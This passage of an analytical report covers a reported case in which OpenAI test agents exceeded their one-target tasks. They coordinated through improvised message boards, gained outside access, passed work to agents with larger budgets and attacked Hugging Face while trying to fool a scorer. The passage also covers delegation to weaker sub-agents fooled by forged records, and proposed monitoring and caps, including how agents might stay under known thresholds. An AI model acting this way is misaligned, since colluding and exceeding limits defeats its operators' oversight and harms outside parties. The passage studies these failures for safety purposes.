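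METR's account has weaknesses. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR caught the reading agents making errors and could not rule out that they had misled it.

#### Which limits failed

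Each agent had a bounded task, but the limits differed in strength:

| Kind of limit | In the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One target and one flaw per agent | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway |
| Resources | A budget for each agent, and isolation | Agents gained outside access and shared what they found |
| Time | Many agents could run for days | Some passed their work to agents with more budget left |
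| How hard it pursues the target | Only a pass counted | Agents rarely gave up, even on impossible tasks |

The agents in the last row acted like the broomstick that keeps fetching water in case the cauldron isn't full. They already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept working to make a pass more certain. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the exchange of messages, which is some support for tighter limits on each agent.

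The agents soon divided the work among themselves. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments that agents gave one another. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so the rest could learn from the result. The group therefore had a broad aim that OpenAI had not given any of its members, and some members put it ahead of their own tasks.

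METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. But the group found no general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and its members sometimes interfered with one another. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the case was mostly collusion, with some miscoordination.

#### How far the case applies to ordinary work

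The attack shows that a small assignment doesn't guarantee small effects. Instructions limiting an agent to "one target, one flaw" did not confine it when it could reach other agents with the same problem.

The case can't show how often business agents would behave this way, because they aren't usually told to break into software and they normally run with more safeguards. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Even in these conditions, most agents did not take part. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that communicated were 6 per cent of the total.

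In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later found that the standard instructions and software from Codex, its coding product, could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own models for a failure it already knew about.

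Other details make the case harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The first improvised messages came from work unrelated to hacking. During training in May, an agent that couldn't reach a protein database it needed left a note asking other agents for the file. Others found such notes and began to leave their own. Business agents are also given tasks they can't complete, such as getting a refund that company rules forbid.

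OpenAI believes this behaviour began because it had trained its models to work with other agents through an approved tool. The models then sometimes cooperated without the tool, and training occasionally rewarded them for it. If that explanation is right, training agents to share large jobs may also make unapproved cooperation more likely.

### When a strong agent relies on a weaker one

Approved cooperation can fail too. A company may save money by having a strong model delegate its reading to a cheaper one. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested what happens when some of the material is false. They asked agents questions about invented events, each with two possible answers. A store of files held the right answer and forged records that supported the wrong one. They counted a result as unsafe when an agent that could otherwise answer correctly gave the wrong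 answer.

They used two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and a simple system of their own. These are the shares of unsafe results in the conditions they emphasise:

| System | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with a weaker sub-agent | Strong model with an equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one forged record | 0.6% | 12% | 11% | 0% |
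| Claude Code, several forged records | 0.6% | 76% | 42% | 0% |
| Codex, one forged record | 0% | 32% | 24% | 0.6% |
| Their own system, several forged records | 0% | Not tested | 61% | 2% |

Delegation to an equally strong model did little harm, so the difference in ability mattered more than delegation itself. But in other conditions the strong model was easy to fool even without delegating. With a different forgery, Codex working alone answered 172 of 180 questions wrong, and with a weaker sub-agent it answered all 180 wrong. When Wang and Mannby removed the signs that a careful reader could notice, Claude Code failed on nearly every question, with or without delegation. Delegation therefore does the most damage when a strong model would detect a deception and a weaker one would not.

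The paper's title slightly overstates its results, because in the second row the combined system did much better than the weaker model alone. In simulations with 18 models, those that resisted one kind of deception tended to be more vulnerable to another. A forged document misled GPT-5.6 Sol every time and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo 25 per cent of the time. An unsupported claim from another agent never misled GPT-5.6 Sol but misled GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58 per cent of trials.

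Part of the problem is that summaries can omit warning signs. When Claude Code's strong model read the several forged records itself, it detected missing details about their origin in all 180 trials. The weaker model's reports included this warning in only 96. The strong model then gave the wrong answer after 22 per cent of the reports with the warning and 64 per cent of those without it. When there was only one forged record, however, the warning made no clear difference.

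In another simulation, five strong models received a worker's report but had no access to the files. They made no mistakes in 780 trials with an honest worker. When an attacker had fooled the worker, the models repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases.

Every agent in this study had the bounded task of answering one question from one set of files, and none exceeded its limits. A limit on access contributed to the failure, because in Claude Code the researchers removed the strong model's tools for reading files. Narrow permissions can contain an attack, but here they also kept the strong model from checking the weaker agent's report against the files. Because the researchers forced the strong model to delegate, the study doesn't show how often these products would rely on a weaker agent's report if they could also read the files.

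### When another agent catches the error

The same study found that checking can work. When the five strong models in the simulation received the original record along with the report, their errors fell to zero, even though the workers were still wrong.

In a smaller test with real files, 15 of 40 answers were wrong without a checker. The number fell to three when a checker required the sub-agent to quote the original record, and to one when the checker had only a warning that the files might be unreliable. With so few trials, the two methods may be equally good. When the researchers told the strong model to read the record directly, it made no mistakes in 40 trials. The deception also failed in a codebase, where an agent could check a claim with one quick search.

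Such a check doesn't have to cancel the saving from cheap agents. If a strong model costs 10p per file and a weaker one costs 1p, reading 35 files costs £3.50 with the strong model and 35p with the weaker one. If the strong model then also reads the one file that the answer depends on, the total rises from 35p to 45p. This works only if the weaker model identifies the right file.

Adding an agent doesn't always add a check. More than 90 per cent of the agents that were already communicating before the attack on Hugging Face quickly joined it. They had the same aim as the attackers, so they had little reason to stop the attack. A useful checker needs a different task and access to the original evidence, and ideally it shouldn't tend to miss the same problems as the other agents.

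### Safeguards for a population of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for large numbers of agents that trade and work together: market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They report no tests of the layers and concede that many of the measures are not fully developed. Some measures have older counterparts, such as insurance and automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, but these arose among people and companies.

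#### Market design

In the proposed market, agents would have only a few monitored connections to the outside world. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to its legal owner, and its registered role would determine which data and tools it could use. Complete isolation would protect people best, but the agents could then do little useful work. Requiring human approval for important actions would let them do more, until they produced more requests than people could read.

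An agent might also have to put down a deposit before taking on important work. If cheating would earn an agent £1,000, and overseers catch one cheat in ten, the deposit, D, has to satisfy

0.1 × D > 0.9 × £1,000,

so it must be more than £9,000. Deposits of that size tie up money and favour large owners. They may also fail against agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, some of which gave up their own chance of success to help the group. An owner who lost money whenever any of its agents misbehaved would have a stronger reason to prevent this.

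Small charges on messages between agents would discourage spam. If each message cost a penny, an agent that sent 20 messages to arrange a delivery would pay 20p, while one that sent 100,000 pointless enquiries would pay £1,000. The charge would also discourage useful messages. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, agents often failed because they consulted too few other agents, and a charge could make this problem worse.

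Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop the agents when activity rose suddenly. The more often they gave false alarms, the more working time the agents would lose. If each alarm stopped all work for two hours, the agents would lose about 1 per cent of their working time with one false alarm a week, and about 8 per cent with one a day.

Safety measures make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could undercut it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for, but acknowledge that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

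#### Safety of each agent

Before entering the market, each agent would have to pass tests of its behaviour and its resistance to manipulation by other agents. Authorised people would also need a reliable way to stop the agent and any work it had passed on.

Testing a model once can cover many copies, which keeps the cost per agent low. But Wang and Mannby's results suggest that testing models singly isn't enough. Twenty models need only 20 single tests, but there are 380 ways to pair one as the orchestrator with another as its sub-agent. Hammond and colleagues also call for testing agents in groups, because developers mostly test them in isolation.

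#### Monitoring

Monitors would watch for groups of agents that suddenly become more capable, gather resources or coordinate more closely. Tomašev and colleagues want some of the warning levels to stay secret, since agents could learn to stay just below a known threshold. The drawback is that honest owners could not be sure what would trigger an intervention.

Close monitoring is expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing to study its 1,300 records, or roughly $300 each. At that rate, investigating a million agents would cost $300 million. Routine checks should cost much less, because METR was reconstructing a complicated attack, but operators would probably still have to limit close study to samples and suspicious cases.

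Warnings also help only if someone acts on them. On 27 June, an alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents using an improvised message board during an earlier run of the test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the shared service they had been using. It restarted testing on 7 July, and the next day agents had a new way to communicate. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. A circuit breaker would have helped only if it had stopped the first run and OpenAI had closed the other communication routes before starting again.

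#### Regulation

The law could hold the owner of a group of agents liable for what they do together, much as it holds a company liable for the work of its staff. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. Governments could also tax or limit the computing power that any one owner or group accumulates.

These rules would apply to companies that ignored voluntary standards. They would also add premiums and paperwork, which would burden small companies most, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend lighter reporting duties for them. Another danger is that a powerful company, or the agents themselves, might gain control of a central authority that can stop agents.

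### A cap on total resources

A limit on each task does not limit the total. If N agents may each spend b, together they may spend N × b, which has no ceiling unless someone also limits N. For example, an agent with a £5 budget might be allowed to create three more agents with the same budget and the same permission. After ten rounds, there could be 88,573 agents with a combined budget of about £443,000, each still within its own limit.

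The simplest remedy is to take each new agent's budget out of its creator's, so that the whole chain can spend only £5. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a looser approach, imposing strict quotas when monitors detect that agents are taking over computing power or creating new agents unusually fast. A permanent cap would apply even if the monitors detected nothing.

In the Hugging Face case, the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the second agent carried on the work. A cap for each task, shared by every agent working on it, would have dealt with this problem. But the agents also used other organisations' computers, and OpenAI's budgets did not cover that use. A cap on the whole test would have been too loose to stop 700 agents out of tens of thousands. A cap on each cooperating group would be tighter, but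 the operator would have to know which agents were cooperating, and OpenAI had not intended any of them to cooperate.

Caps also leave some worthwhile work undone when demand is high. An operator could reduce this loss by charging for the limited resources, as with the three teams that shared a computer, so that the least valuable work is dropped first. A cap at one company would not reduce total demand, because customers could go to a competitor. Only a rule covering all suppliers would limit the total, and even that would do little to prevent harms that need few resources, such as the leak of a dangerous secret.
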